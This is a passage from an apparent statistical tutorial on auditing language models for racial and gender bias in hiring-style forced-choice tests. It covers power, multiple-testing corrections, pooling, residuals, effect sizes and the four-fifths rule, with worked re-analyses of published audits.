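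In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) estimated power by simulation. They gave models the same synthetic profile under six kinds of name, one for each combination of three racial groups and two genders, and asked for a decision and a score on hiring, lending or medical triage. To test the scores, they shuffled the group labels within each set of six versions and checked whether the real labels produced unusually large differences between group averages. They measured the effect as a shift in one group's scores, in units of the standard deviation across repeated calls on the same input.

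An earlier version of their power analysis simulated one call per version of a profile, although the test averaged two or three. Averaging m calls reduces the noise by a factor of about √m, so the earlier analysis understated power by roughly a factor of two. The corrected estimates follow.

| Profiles | Calls per version | Power for a shift of 0.8 | Power for a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
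| 24 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.48 |

The correction made some null results more informative. With 12 profiles and three calls per version, the lending and triage tests of the main model would have detected a shift of 0.8 about nine times in ten. The correction also undermined the researchers' explanation of their hiring results. They had argued that significant differences appeared at 24 profiles because power first became adequate there, but in the corrected analysis, power against a large shift crossed the usual 80% threshold well before 24 profiles.

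For a shift of 0.5, Morla and colleagues recommend 36 profiles with three calls per version over 50 profiles with two. Both designs have a power of 0.97 and use a similar number of calls per group, 108 and 100. They prefer three calls because the third also improves their estimate of the noise.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Repeated calls are almost as useful as new profiles in that simulation. Every profile appears under all six kinds of name, so differences in profile quality cancel out, and the simulated demographic effect is the same for every profile, so only the noise between calls remains. In a forced-choice audit, however, the model's preference usually depends on the particular names in the list, and repeating the same list does not average out that variation.

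Suppose the auditor can afford T answers and collects M answers to each list. If V_between is the variance of a group's selection probability across lists and V_within is the average variance among answers to one list, the variance of the overall share is

(M × V_between + V_within) / T.

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives an expression of this form for a different kind of average over prompts. Only the first term depends on M, so one answer per list is best whenever lists differ and making a new list takes no more work than reusing an old one. Lists of names drawn from a pool meet that condition.

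New lists sometimes take extra resources to make, particularly when each needs a set of carefully matched résumés. If making a new list takes as many resources as c model calls and the intraclass correlation is ρ, the best number of answers per list is about √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ). For c = 20 and ρ = 0.2, this is about nine. At temperature 0 the correlation is close to 1, so one answer per list is again best.

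The supply of items can also run out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares ways of allocating a budget on a set of 200 items, where differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance. The best plan used a pilot of 30 items, then added the other 170, and only then added new wordings of the prompt. A plan that kept to one wording stopped improving once it had used every item. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) points out that if the target is the average over a fixed set, differences between items add no sampling error once the sample includes the whole set. Further calls then reduce only the noise in the answers.

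Whether to add more names or more trials depends on the conclusion the auditor wants to draw. The next table gives the minimum detectable share at the 5% level with 80% power, assuming, as before, that selection rates for individual names have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in all four groups.

| Names per group | Trials | Conclusion about these names | Conclusion about names in general |
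|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200 | 35.1% | 40.7% |
| 40 | 2,000 | 28.2% | 37.5% |
| 400 | 200 | 35.1% | 35.8% |
| 400 | 2,000 | 28.2% | 30.0% |

With 40 names per group, running ten times as many trials barely improves a conclusion about names in general. Using 400 names with the original 200 trials improves it more, without extra model calls, provided that the auditor can find enough suitable names.

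Trials should also vary the prompt's wording, since results from one template may not hold for another. An auditor can divide 200 trials evenly among five templates without reducing the power to detect a preference that all five share. But 40 trials per template are too few to test each one separately, because the minimum detectable share would be about 48%.

A small pilot can show whether answers vary more within prompts or between them. In *The Dice Roll Method*, a study of brand recommendations, Żatuchin (2026) proposes repeating each prompt 4 × R/V times, where R is the variance between answers to the same prompt and V is the variance between prompts. At that number, real differences between prompts make up 80% of the variance in the averaged answers. For 250 distinct questions, the rule gave fewer than one repeat per question. For five versions of one question about gifts, the estimates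 were too uncertain to set any number. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product using the method. He withdrew an earlier set of fixed recommendations after finding that they rested on synthetic data.

That rule gives the number of repeats needed to distinguish one prompt from another, not the number needed to detect a preference. In Żatuchin's simulation of a single prompt under two conditions, five runs per condition had only 15% to 19% power to detect a large difference in the number of brands named. Reaching 80% power took 15 to 25 runs. An auditor should therefore estimate the design effect from the pilot and use the power formula to choose the number of trials.

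## How should results for many occupations be tested together?

A 5% significance level limits the chance of a false rejection in a single test, but most audits run a separate test for each occupation. If a model selected all groups equally in 40 occupations, the tests would reject equal selection in two of them on average, because 40 × 0.05 = 2. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false rejection is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, and the chance of five or more is about 5%. Two or three rejections out of 40 are therefore weak evidence of unequal selection, but chance could not plausibly explain all of the rejections if there were 38.

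Multiple-testing procedures reduce false alarms by using a stricter threshold for each p-value. They apply to a family of tests, the set over which the auditor wants to control an error rate. Some procedures control the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false rejection in the family. Others control the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false rejections among all rejections.

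### How the procedures work

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 40 tests, each p-value must be below 0.05/40 = 0.00125, which requires a chi-square statistic above 15.79 when there are four groups. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the family-wise error rate is at most 40 × 0.00125 = 5%. This holds whether or not the tests are independent.

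Sture Holm published a less strict version in 1979:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), the next with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and reject equal selection for all the earlier ones.

Suppose that equal selection is true in m₀ of the m occupations. Holm's procedure can make at most m − m₀ correct rejections before its first false one, so the threshold for that false rejection is at most 0.05/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ p-values falls below 0.05/m₀ is at most 5%, so the chance of making any false rejection is also at most 5%. Bonferroni's procedure gives the same guarantee, but Holm's rejects everything that Bonferroni's does and sometimes more, so Bonferroni's only advantage is that it is simpler.

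Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a procedure for the false discovery rate in 1995:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 × 1/m, the next with 0.05 × 2/m, and so on up to 0.05.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is at or below its threshold. Reject equal selection for that test and every test before it, including any that missed their own thresholds.

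If all m baselines were true and every test used the same cut-off t, about mt p-values would fall below t by chance. If R p-values actually fall below t, then mt/R is a cautious estimate of the proportion of rejections that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses the largest t that keeps this estimate at 5% or less.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or have some forms of positive dependence. Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli later showed that dividing every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m extends this guarantee to any dependence. The divisor is 3.38 for 16 tests and 4.28 for 40, so the correction considerably reduces power.

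### An example with 16 occupations

The second experiment in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* shows how the procedures differ. Each prompt offered a man and a woman of the same race who both disclosed a current or past disability. Four of the five models showed a highly significant gender preference in all 16 occupations, with every chi-square statistic at least 22.7 on 1 degree of freedom. Qwen2.5-7B's preferences were much weaker. Its eight smallest p-values, all 0.0021 or less, are significant under every procedure. The next five are closer to the thresholds.

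| Rank | Occupation | p | Bonferroni threshold | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Cashier | 0.0027 | 0.0031 | 0.0063 | 0.0281 | 0.0083 |
| 10 | Market research analyst | 0.0059 | 0.0031 | 0.0071 | 0.0313 | 0.0092 |
| 11 | Sociologist | 0.0068 | 0.0031 | 0.0083 | 0.0344 | 0.0102 |
| 12 | Forest technician | 0.0356 | 0.0031 | 0.0100 | 0.0375 | 0.0111 |
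| 13 | Data scientist | 0.1610 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 | 0.0406 | 0.0120 |

Without a correction, 12 of the 16 occupations are significant. Bonferroni leaves 9, Holm 11, Benjamini–Hochberg 12 and Benjamini–Yekutieli 11. Forest technician is the only occupation that is significant under Benjamini–Hochberg but not under Holm.

That disagreement has little practical importance. The experiment's 25,600 samples come to about 1,600 choices per occupation. With that many choices, the statistic of 4.42 for forest technicians means that Qwen chose one gender about 52.6% of the time. Even the largest statistic, 30.6 for legal assistants, corresponds to a share of only about 57%.

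### Recalculating the 40-occupation audit

Nghiem and colleagues tested each occupation at the 5% level without correcting for multiple testing. Their published percentages are detailed enough to recalculate all 160 tests on the four-name lists. The table treats each combination of model and gender as a family of 40 tests.

| Significant occupations out of 40 | Uncorrected | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
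|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, male names | 38 | 37 | 37 | 38 | 37 |
| GPT-3.5, female names | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Llama 3, male names | 36 | 31 | 34 | 36 | 35 |
| Llama 3, female names | 39 | 37 | 39 | 39 | 39 |

The 38 occupations with significant results for male names in GPT-3.5 include architect, which the paper's text lists as nonsignificant, probably by mistake. Of the 38, only social worker, with a chi-square statistic of 8.76, loses significance after a Bonferroni correction.

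For Llama 3 and male names, the Bonferroni correction removes five occupations: interior designer (15.00), psychologist (13.72), physician (12.88), social worker (11.60) and janitor (9.64). Holm restores the first three. In four of the five, a group other than White was the most frequent choice, so Bonferroni raises the share of occupations in which White names lead from 18 of 36 to 17 of 31.

All 80 tests on the eight-name lists remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, since the largest p-value is about 0.0001. Most of the imbalances are large enough to be significant under any reasonable procedure, so the lack of a correction makes almost no difference to the paper's main conclusion.

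### Why tests for different occupations are related

Nghiem and colleagues drew new lists at random for each occupation, so for conclusions about these particular names and models, the tests are independent.

For conclusions about names in general, the results for different occupations are dependent, because the audit used the same model and the same 40 names per group for every occupation. If the White men's names happened to include several that GPT-3.5 selects more often for reasons unrelated to race, such as being short or common, the White share would rise in many occupations at once. Sending identical lists for every occupation would create a stronger dependence, which would affect even conclusions about the fixed pool of names.

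Separate audits can also share this source of error. The disability study used the same 320 first names, and so did *Bias in the Tails* (2026), which attached them to synthetic résumés. If all three audits found a preference for the same group, their agreement would be weaker evidence about names in general than agreement among three audits that used separate name pools.

Dependence doesn't change the average number of false rejections, but it concentrates them in fewer audits. In an extreme case, the auditor uses the same 200 lists for all 40 occupations and the model ignores the occupation. The 40 tests then all give the same result. If equal selection is true, 95% of such audits have no false rejections and 5% have 40. The average is still two, but the chance of at least one false rejection is 5%, whereas it would be 87% if the tests were independent.

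Bonferroni and Holm remain valid here, though they are stricter than necessary. Benjamini–Hochberg is usually reasonable too, because a shared pool of names tends to push the statistics up or down together. Its formal guarantee doesn't cover every set of positively related chi-square statistics, so an auditor who wants a guarantee can also report the Benjamini–Yekutieli result.

None of these procedures can correct p-values that are wrong to begin with. If selection rates for individual names have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, as assumed earlier, each statistic is on average about 2.4 times too large for conclusions about names in general. Even if the model had no general preference between groups, about 14 of 40 tests would be significant at the 5% level instead of two, and three or four would remain significant after the Bonferroni correction.

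The auditor should therefore divide each statistic by 2.4 first and then correct for multiple tests. With Bonferroni, this leaves 31 significant occupations for GPT-3.5 and male names, and 23 for Llama 3, compared with 37 and 31 under Bonferroni alone. If names do vary that much, this variation affects the count more than the number of tests does.

### Which tests belong to one family?

Which tests belong in a family depends on the claim they are meant to support. An auditor who decided in advance to study only police officers has one test and needs no correction. An auditor who runs 40 tests and then writes about only the most striking occupation still has a family of 40.

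Treating the 160 tests by Nghiem and colleagues as a single family would suit the claim that the report lists every combination of occupation, gender and model with unequal selection. The results barely change:

| Significant tests out of 160 | Four families of 40 | One family of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 145 | 142 |
| Holm | 150 | 148 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 153 | 153 |

The choice of family matters more when the evidence is weaker. If the gender tests for all five models in the disability study form one family of 80, the Bonferroni threshold falls from 0.0031 to 0.0006, and the number of significant occupations for Qwen falls from 9 to 5. Holm's method still finds 11 because the other four models' 64 tests all have tiny p-values. It rejects those null hypotheses first, then tests Qwen's weaker results against the same thresholds as in a family of 16.

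Benjamini–Hochberg also gives 12 for Qwen in both cases, but the larger family raises the threshold for forest technicians from 0.0375 to 0.0475, because they move from 12th out of 16 to 76th out of 80. Adding tests that are sure to be significant makes it easier for borderline ones to reach significance. An auditor could exploit this by padding a study with occupations where the model's preference is already known. The procedure would still control the average proportion of false rejections across the whole family, but readers who cared only about the borderline occupations would have much less protection.

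Auditors often try several prompt templates before settling on one, so they can easily leave the tests on the other templates out of the family. Suppose an auditor tries five templates on a model that selects equally in all 40 occupations, and reports only the template with the most significant results. If the tests are independent, that template will have between three and four false rejections on average instead of two. Also choosing among models, temperatures or rules for reading the answers raises this number further.

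Lin recommends defining the family of tests before collecting data. In that workflow, the main hypotheses form a small family, and the researcher applies Holm's procedure if that family contains more than one test. For a larger but limited set of exploratory tests, the researcher can control the false discovery rate. When exploration has no fixed limit, the researcher should report estimates with confidence intervals and not claim statistical significance. Lin also asks researchers to disclose every comparison they ran, including prompts they tried and abandoned.

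The main hypothesis of a forced-choice audit could be that a model selects groups equally across all occupations combined, with the 40 separate tests as a follow-up. Testing it requires a way to combine the occupations' results.

### Pooling the counts

The simplest way is to add up each group's counts over all occupations and run one chi-square test on the totals. This can detect a preference too small to show up in any single occupation's trials. If a model chose White names 30% of the time in every occupation, a test on one occupation's 200 trials would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the preference, while a test on all 8,000 trials would almost certainly reject equal selection.

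Pooling can also hide large preferences that point in different directions. GPT-3.5's choices among men's names for translator and police officer are an example.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | χ² | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 8 | 11 | 37 | 144 | 245.8 | 3 |
| Police officer | 144 | 39 | 11 | 6 | 248.3 | 3 |
| Sum of the two statistics | | | | | 494.1 | 6 |
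| Pooled counts | 152 | 50 | 48 | 150 | 104.1 | 3 |
| Heterogeneity | | | | | 390.0 | 3 |

The model strongly favoured Asian names for one job and White names for the other. This pattern disappears in the pooled counts, where White and Asian names have almost equal shares, 38% and 37.5%, and the model appears to favour both groups moderately.

The last row measures what pooling conceals. A group's share in one occupation differs from 1/k for two reasons: its average share over all occupations differs from 1/k, and its share in this occupation differs from that average. When the auditor squares these differences and adds them up over occupations, weighting each by its number of trials, the cross-products cancel. The sum of the separate statistics therefore splits exactly into two parts:

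sum of separate statistics = pooled statistic + heterogeneity.

The pooled part measures how far the average shares are from 1/k. The heterogeneity part measures how much the occupations differ from one another. Here it accounts for 79% of the total.

The heterogeneity part approximately follows a chi-square distribution only if every group's true share is 1/k in every occupation. If the average shares may be unequal, the auditor should use the ordinary test of homogeneity to check whether occupations differ. This test takes its expected counts from the pooled data. For these two occupations, it gives a statistic of about 278 on 3 degrees of freedom, compared with 390 for the heterogeneity part. The statistic is smaller mainly because the biggest differences are in the White and Asian columns, where the expected counts are 76 and 75 instead of 50. Both values are far larger than chance would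 produce.

Applying the same split to all 40 occupations shows a difference between the two models that does not appear in their counts of significant tests (38 and 36).

| Male names, 40 occupations | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Pooled χ² | Heterogeneity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 45.9% | 15.3% | 14.2% | 24.6% | 2,078 | 1,665 | 3,743 |
| Llama 3 | 36.6% | 17.4% | 21.6% | 24.5% | 652 | 2,395 | 3,047 |

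If both models selected all groups equally, the pooled statistics would average 3 and the heterogeneity statistics 117. All four are much larger, so each model has both an overall preference and preferences that vary by occupation. For GPT-3.5, the overall preference makes up 56% of the total chi-square. For Llama 3 it makes up only 21%, and most of the imbalance comes from favouring different groups for different jobs.

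The pooled shares depend on which occupations the auditor included. An audit with more jobs like translator and yoga teacher, where GPT-3.5 favoured Asian men's names, would give a lower White share even if the model were unchanged. An employer could weight the occupations by how often it hires for each. A general audit has no obviously correct mix, so its pooled result describes the model's behaviour on the jobs tested.

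Pooling also makes the limited number of names more important, because the 8,000 trials still use only 40 names per group. If names vary as much as assumed above, and each name has the same advantage in every occupation, the pooled statistic is about 58 times too large for a conclusion about names in general. Dividing by 58 leaves about 36 for GPT-3.5, which is still highly significant, and about 11 for Llama 3, with a p-value of about 0.01. The heterogeneity result is less affected by the small number of names, because a name with the same advantage everywhere adds nothing to the differences between occupations. Hierarchical models can jointly estimate the overall preference, its variation between occupations and the variation between names.

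### Why counting significant occupations is a poor measure of bias

Audits often summarize their results as the number or percentage of significant tests. That number depends heavily on the number of trials, even when the model's behaviour stays the same. In the example of a model that chooses White names 30% of the time in every occupation, about 10 of 40 tests would be significant with 200 trials each, about 32 with 818 trials, and nearly 40 with 2,000.

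A count of significant results also gives each one the same weight. GPT-3.5's 72% White share for police officers and Qwen's 52.6% share for one gender among forest technicians each add one to that model's total. A nonsignificant result adds nothing, even when the audit had too few trials to rule out a sizeable preference.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) report a well-known figure of this kind in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They added names to more than 500 real résumés and ranked them against more than 500 job descriptions with three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can measure their similarity. They then took the top 10% of résumés for each job description and used chi-square tests to check whether White and Black names appeared equally often. White names were significantly favoured in 85.1%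 of the 27 tests (nine occupations for each of three models) and Black names in 8.6%.

(The second percentage can't come from 27 tests, since 8.6% of 27 is 2.3. Seven out of 81 would fit, as would 69 out of 81 for the first, so the published figures may count three versions of each test.)

The 27 tests provide less evidence than 27 independent tests would, because all three models descend from the same base model, Mistral-7B, and one is a further-trained version of another. The tests also differ greatly in size. If each one combined all the job descriptions for its occupation, it would cover about 4,750 selections for human resources workers and about 105,000 for accountants, based on the numbers of résumés and descriptions. A small preference would therefore be much more likely to reach significance for accountants.

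The choice of names mattered even more. Wilson and Caliskan had picked White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the relative sizes of the two populations. When they repeated the tests with White and Black names of similar frequency, Black names were favoured in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. No correction for multiple testing would have revealed this reversal, because most results in each version were significant.

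In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the 85.1% does not measure the size of the preference. A top 50 with 30 White and 20 Black candidates could count the same as one with 50 White candidates and no Black candidates. But they also misread the figure as the chance that White candidates will rank higher in a given set of equally qualified candidates. It is the share of tests, each covering many rankings, that found a significant preference. A model could favour White names in only 55% of individual rankings and still produce a significant result in every occupation.

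Their re-analysis shows how different the two quantities can be. In the original study, White men's names were significantly favoured over Black men's in all 27 tests. For one of the three models, GritLM, Wilson and colleagues took each ranking and divided the lower of the two groups' selection rates by the higher. The ratio averaged 0.763 (95% confidence interval 0.759 to 0.768) and was below 0.8, a common rule of thumb for adverse impact in US employment, in 55.4% of rankings.

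Even 55.4% should be compared with what chance would produce. If independent coin tosses decided the race of each of 50 selected candidates, the ratio would be below 0.8 about 48% of the time, because a split of 22 to 28 is enough. In real rankings the selections aren't independent, since versions of the same good résumé tend to rank close together. The right comparison would therefore shuffle the race labels in the same rankings.

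Wilson and colleagues also tried a stricter cut-off of 0.666 because they took 20 to 30 to be the smallest significant split of 50 candidates. The share of rankings below the cut-off fell to 20.7%. But a goodness-of-fit test on that split gives a statistic of 2.00 and a p-value of 0.16. The split is significant only under the two-sample formula, which doubles the statistic to 4.00. The smallest significant split under the correct test is 18 to 32, a ratio of 0.56.

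A list of estimated preferences with confidence intervals avoids most of these problems. Gao and colleagues report their gender results this way for thirteen models that judged otherwise identical male and female profiles. GPT-3.5 answered yes to men 1.92 percentage points more often, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.71 to 2.13. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini's gap was 0.11 points in favour of men, and its interval included zero. A count of significant models would have counted GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku equally, although they favoured opposite genders and Claude 3 Haiku's gap was about three times as large.

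## Which group is favoured, and by how much?

A chi-square test can reject equal selection without identifying the group that the model favours or neglects. In the audit by Nghiem and colleagues, for example, the test rejected equal selection in GPT-3.5's choices of male social workers (χ² = 8.76, p = 0.033). The published summary table lists social worker among the seven occupations in which the model chose Asian men's names most often. Asian names did come first, but by only three selections, and the significant result is due to a shortage of Hispanic names.

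### Adjusted residuals

An adjusted residual measures how far one group's count lies from its expected count, in standard deviations:

adjusted residual = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − 1/k)).

With 200 trials and four groups, the denominator of each adjusted residual is √37.5, or about 6.12. If the baseline is true, each residual approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

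| Social workers | Count | Share | 95% interval for the share | Adjusted residual | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 55 | 27.5% | 21.8% to 34.1% | +0.82 | 0.41 |
| Black | 55 | 27.5% | 21.8% to 34.1% | +0.82 | 0.41 |
| Hispanic | 32 | 16.0% | 11.6% to 21.7% | −2.94 | 0.003 |
| Asian | 58 | 29.0% | 23.2% to 35.6% | +1.31 | 0.19 |

The square of an adjusted residual is the chi-square statistic for one group against all the others combined. For Hispanic names it is 8.64. The full statistic is 8.76, so only 0.12 comes from differences among the other three groups.

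Looking at four residuals means running four tests. A Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level to 0.0125 and raises the threshold to ±2.50, and the Hispanic residual is still outside this range. It would not be significant after a correction for all 160 residuals in 40 occupations, which raises the threshold to about ±3.6. If the conclusion were about Hispanic names in general, allowing for the variation between names assumed earlier would shrink the residual to about −1.9.

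The chi-square function in the statistics program R returns the adjusted residuals as "stdres". It also returns values called "residuals", which are divided by √E alone. With four groups, these values have a standard deviation of 0.87 instead of 1, and the Hispanic value is −2.55. An auditor who compares them with 1.96 will miss some real departures.

The overall test can be significant even when no individual residual is. For example, counts of 61, 61, 39 and 39 give a statistic of 9.68 (p ≈ 0.02), but every adjusted residual is 1.80 in size (p ≈ 0.07). The evidence against equal selection comes from the difference between the two pairs of groups rather than any single group.

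### Comparing groups with each other

A residual compares a group's share of the choices with 1/k, not with the other groups' shares. Among GPT-3.5's male police officers, the Black count is below the expected 50, but only because White names received 144 of the 200 choices. Black names received 39 of the remaining 56.

The auditor can compare two groups directly with the even-split test described earlier. For counts a and b, the statistic is (a − b)²/(a + b) on 1 degree of freedom. Four groups make six pairs, so these tests need a correction for multiple comparisons too.

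Among social workers, the comparison of Asian with Hispanic names gives a chi-square statistic of 26²/90 = 7.51 and a p-value of 0.006, below Holm's first threshold of 0.05/6 = 0.0083. The next smallest p-values, for White and Black names against Hispanic names, are both 0.014, which is above the next threshold of 0.01, so the procedure stops. The auditor can say that the model chose Hispanic names less than a quarter of the time and less often than Asian names. The data do not establish an order among the other three groups.

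### Counting the most-chosen group

If we count the occupations in which each group was selected most often, a lead of three selections counts the same as the lead of 107 for translators. For GPT-3.5's male names, flight attendant and interior designer also count as Asian-led occupations, with leads of four and seven selections.

Kenneth Hung and William Fithian proved in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (2019) that an auditor can check a lead by comparing the winner with the runner-up in an ordinary two-sided test, without correcting for having picked the winner after seeing the data. The table shows the results of this test at the 5% level for each occupation with a significant chi-square result. These results are not corrected for the number of occupations.

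| Male names | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, most chosen | 30 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 38 |
| GPT-3.5, significant lead | 27 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 31 |
| Llama 3, most chosen | 18 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 36 |
| Llama 3, significant lead | 17 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 26 |

Most of the leads that drop out belonged to groups other than White. Llama 3 looks fairly varied in the published count, where White names lead in half of the occupations. Among occupations with a clear leader, they lead in about two thirds. (One of GPT-3.5's 27, physician, is borderline, with 83 choices against 59 and a p-value of 0.044.)

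A count of winners also omits the groups that lost. The next table counts GPT-3.5's adjusted residuals beyond ±2.50 across all 40 occupations.

| GPT-3.5, male names | Significantly above 25% | Significantly below 25% |
|---|---|---|
| White | 31 | 2 |
| Black | 1 | 28 |
| Hispanic | 0 | 29 |
| Asian | 7 | 13 |

The residuals distinguish Asian names from Black and Hispanic names more clearly than the count of winners does. Asian names were chosen most often in seven occupations, Black names in one and Hispanic names in none. By the residuals, Black and Hispanic names were chosen significantly less often than equal selection would predict in about 70% of occupations, and Asian names in about a third. With a stricter threshold that corrects for testing 160 residuals, the shortfalls remain significant in 24 occupations for Black names and 19 for Hispanic names.

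### Three measures of size

The easiest measure to read is a group's share minus 1/k, in percentage points. Its confidence interval comes from the interval for the share. A good choice is the Wilson interval, which contains every true share p that satisfies

|observed share − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For Hispanic social workers, the difference is −9.0 points, with a 95% interval from −13.4 to −3.3.

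The effect size w, introduced earlier for planning the number of trials, summarizes all the groups at once. An auditor can calculate it from the observed statistic:

w = √(χ²/n).

The maximum of w for k groups is √(k − 1), or 1.73 for four groups. Chance alone pushes w above zero, even when a model selects all groups equally. In that case the chi-square statistic averages k − 1, so 200 trials with four groups typically produce a w of about √(3/200) = 0.12.

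The auditor can compute a 90% interval for w from the noncentral chi-square distribution used for power calculations. The lower limit uses the noncentrality λ at which a statistic at least as large as the observed one would occur 5% of the time, and the upper limit uses the λ at which a statistic no larger than the observed one would occur 5% of the time. Each limit is the square root of λ/n. The 90% level matches a 5% test because the chi-square test rejects only for large values. For social workers, a 95% interval would include zero even though the test rejects equal selection.

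The third measure is the ratio of the lowest selection share to the highest. If those groups have counts a and b, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/a + 1/b), and the 95% interval runs from

(a/b) × e^(−1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)) to (a/b) × e^(+1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)).

This interval treats the two groups as if the auditor had chosen them in advance. Picking the most and least selected groups after seeing the counts makes the ratio look lower than it is, especially in small audits.

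| GPT-3.5, male names | Largest difference from 25% (95% interval) | w (90% interval) | Lowest/highest (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poet | +3.0 points (−2.8 to +9.6) | 0.07 (0 to 0.14) | 0.84 (0.57 to 1.24) |
| Social worker | −9.0 points (−13.4 to −3.3) | 0.21 (0.04 to 0.31) | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.85) |
| Police officer | +47.0 points (+40.4 to +52.8) | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.22) | 0.04 (0.02 to 0.09) |

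(The noncentral method assumes shares near 1/k, so the interval for police officers uses an ordinary large-sample standard error for w instead.)

Textbooks often call a w of 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. If one of four groups gains and the others share the loss equally, the top group's share at those values is 29%, 38% and 47%. At the medium value, a hiring tool would pick one group 38% of the time and each of the others 21%, which most people would call a large problem. Reporting percentage points is safer because it lets most readers judge the consequences themselves.

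### Significance in very large samples

Because χ² = nw², the statistic for a fixed preference grows in proportion to the number of trials, n. A model that splits its choices 51% to 49% has a w of 0.02 and a statistic of 0.0004n, which reaches 3.84, the 5% threshold for two groups, at about 9,600 trials.

| Trials split 51% to 49% | χ² | p |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
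| 10,000 | 4.00 | 0.046 |
| 100,000 | 40.00 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Joseph Berkson argued in *Some Difficulties of Interpretation Encountered in the Application of the Chi-Square Test* (1938) that real data hardly ever follow a theoretical distribution exactly, so a large enough sample will almost always reject it. He concluded that running the test teaches nothing if the analyst already knows it will reject. The objection is fairly strong for language models, because model calls are cheap and no one expects a model's shares to equal exactly 1/k. The test is still useful at 200 trials, where a rejection requires a sizeable preference.

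Tables of p-values from large audits can therefore be nearly uninformative. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* reports a p-value of 0.0000 for both Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini when they chose between a man and a woman for a human resources specialist job. The chi-square statistics are 26.3 for Qwen and 1,210 for GPT-4o-mini. Each model made about 1,600 choices. Qwen chose one gender about 56% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini about 93%.

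The study's first experiment asked models to choose among a candidate who disclosed a disability, one who reported having none and one who declined to answer. All five models again have p-values of 0.0000, with chi-square statistics from 46,700 for Gemma2-9B to 128,000 for Qwen. If each model made all 102,000 choices, w ranges from 0.68 to 1.12. The row for all the models combined has a statistic of 381,000, about three times the largest for any one model, but only because it has five times as many choices. Its w is 0.86, in the middle of the range.

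### The four-fifths rule

The best-known cut-off for the ratio of the lowest selection rate to the highest comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under their four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant.

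The guidelines lost much of their official support in 2026. On June 9, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal outcomes regardless of an employer's likely intent. The opinion describes the guidelines as "still in effect today" and does not discuss the four-fifths rule. It also accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination. The opinion lacks the force of law, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in its client alert *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), and employers can still face claims based on unequal outcomes.

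Two of the four agencies have since moved away from the guidelines. The federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to them from its hiring regulations, and the Labor Department rescinded its regulations that contained them, according to HR Daily Advisor. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 withdrawing its own version, effective January 2027. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives this timetable but calls such dates aspirational. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

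Even if the guidelines were withdrawn, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act would still let private plaintiffs and state agencies challenge a selection procedure that causes unequal outcomes. However, a case about this kind of liability is heading to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*. An auditor can still use 0.8 as a rough guide to the size of a disparity, but a ratio below it is not a legal finding.

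### Where the rule and the test disagree

Suppose a model picks four groups 13, 9, 9 and 9 times. The ratio of the lowest count to the highest is 9/13 = 0.69, well below 0.8, but the chi-square statistic is only 1.20, with a p-value of 0.75. The same happens in real data on GPT-3.5's choices of male singers, where the lowest and highest counts are 44 and 56, a ratio of 0.79, and the p-value is 0.49.

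The opposite happens when a model picks one group 5,100 times and the other 4,900 times. The ratio of 0.96 passes comfortably, but the test rejects equal selection (p = 0.046).

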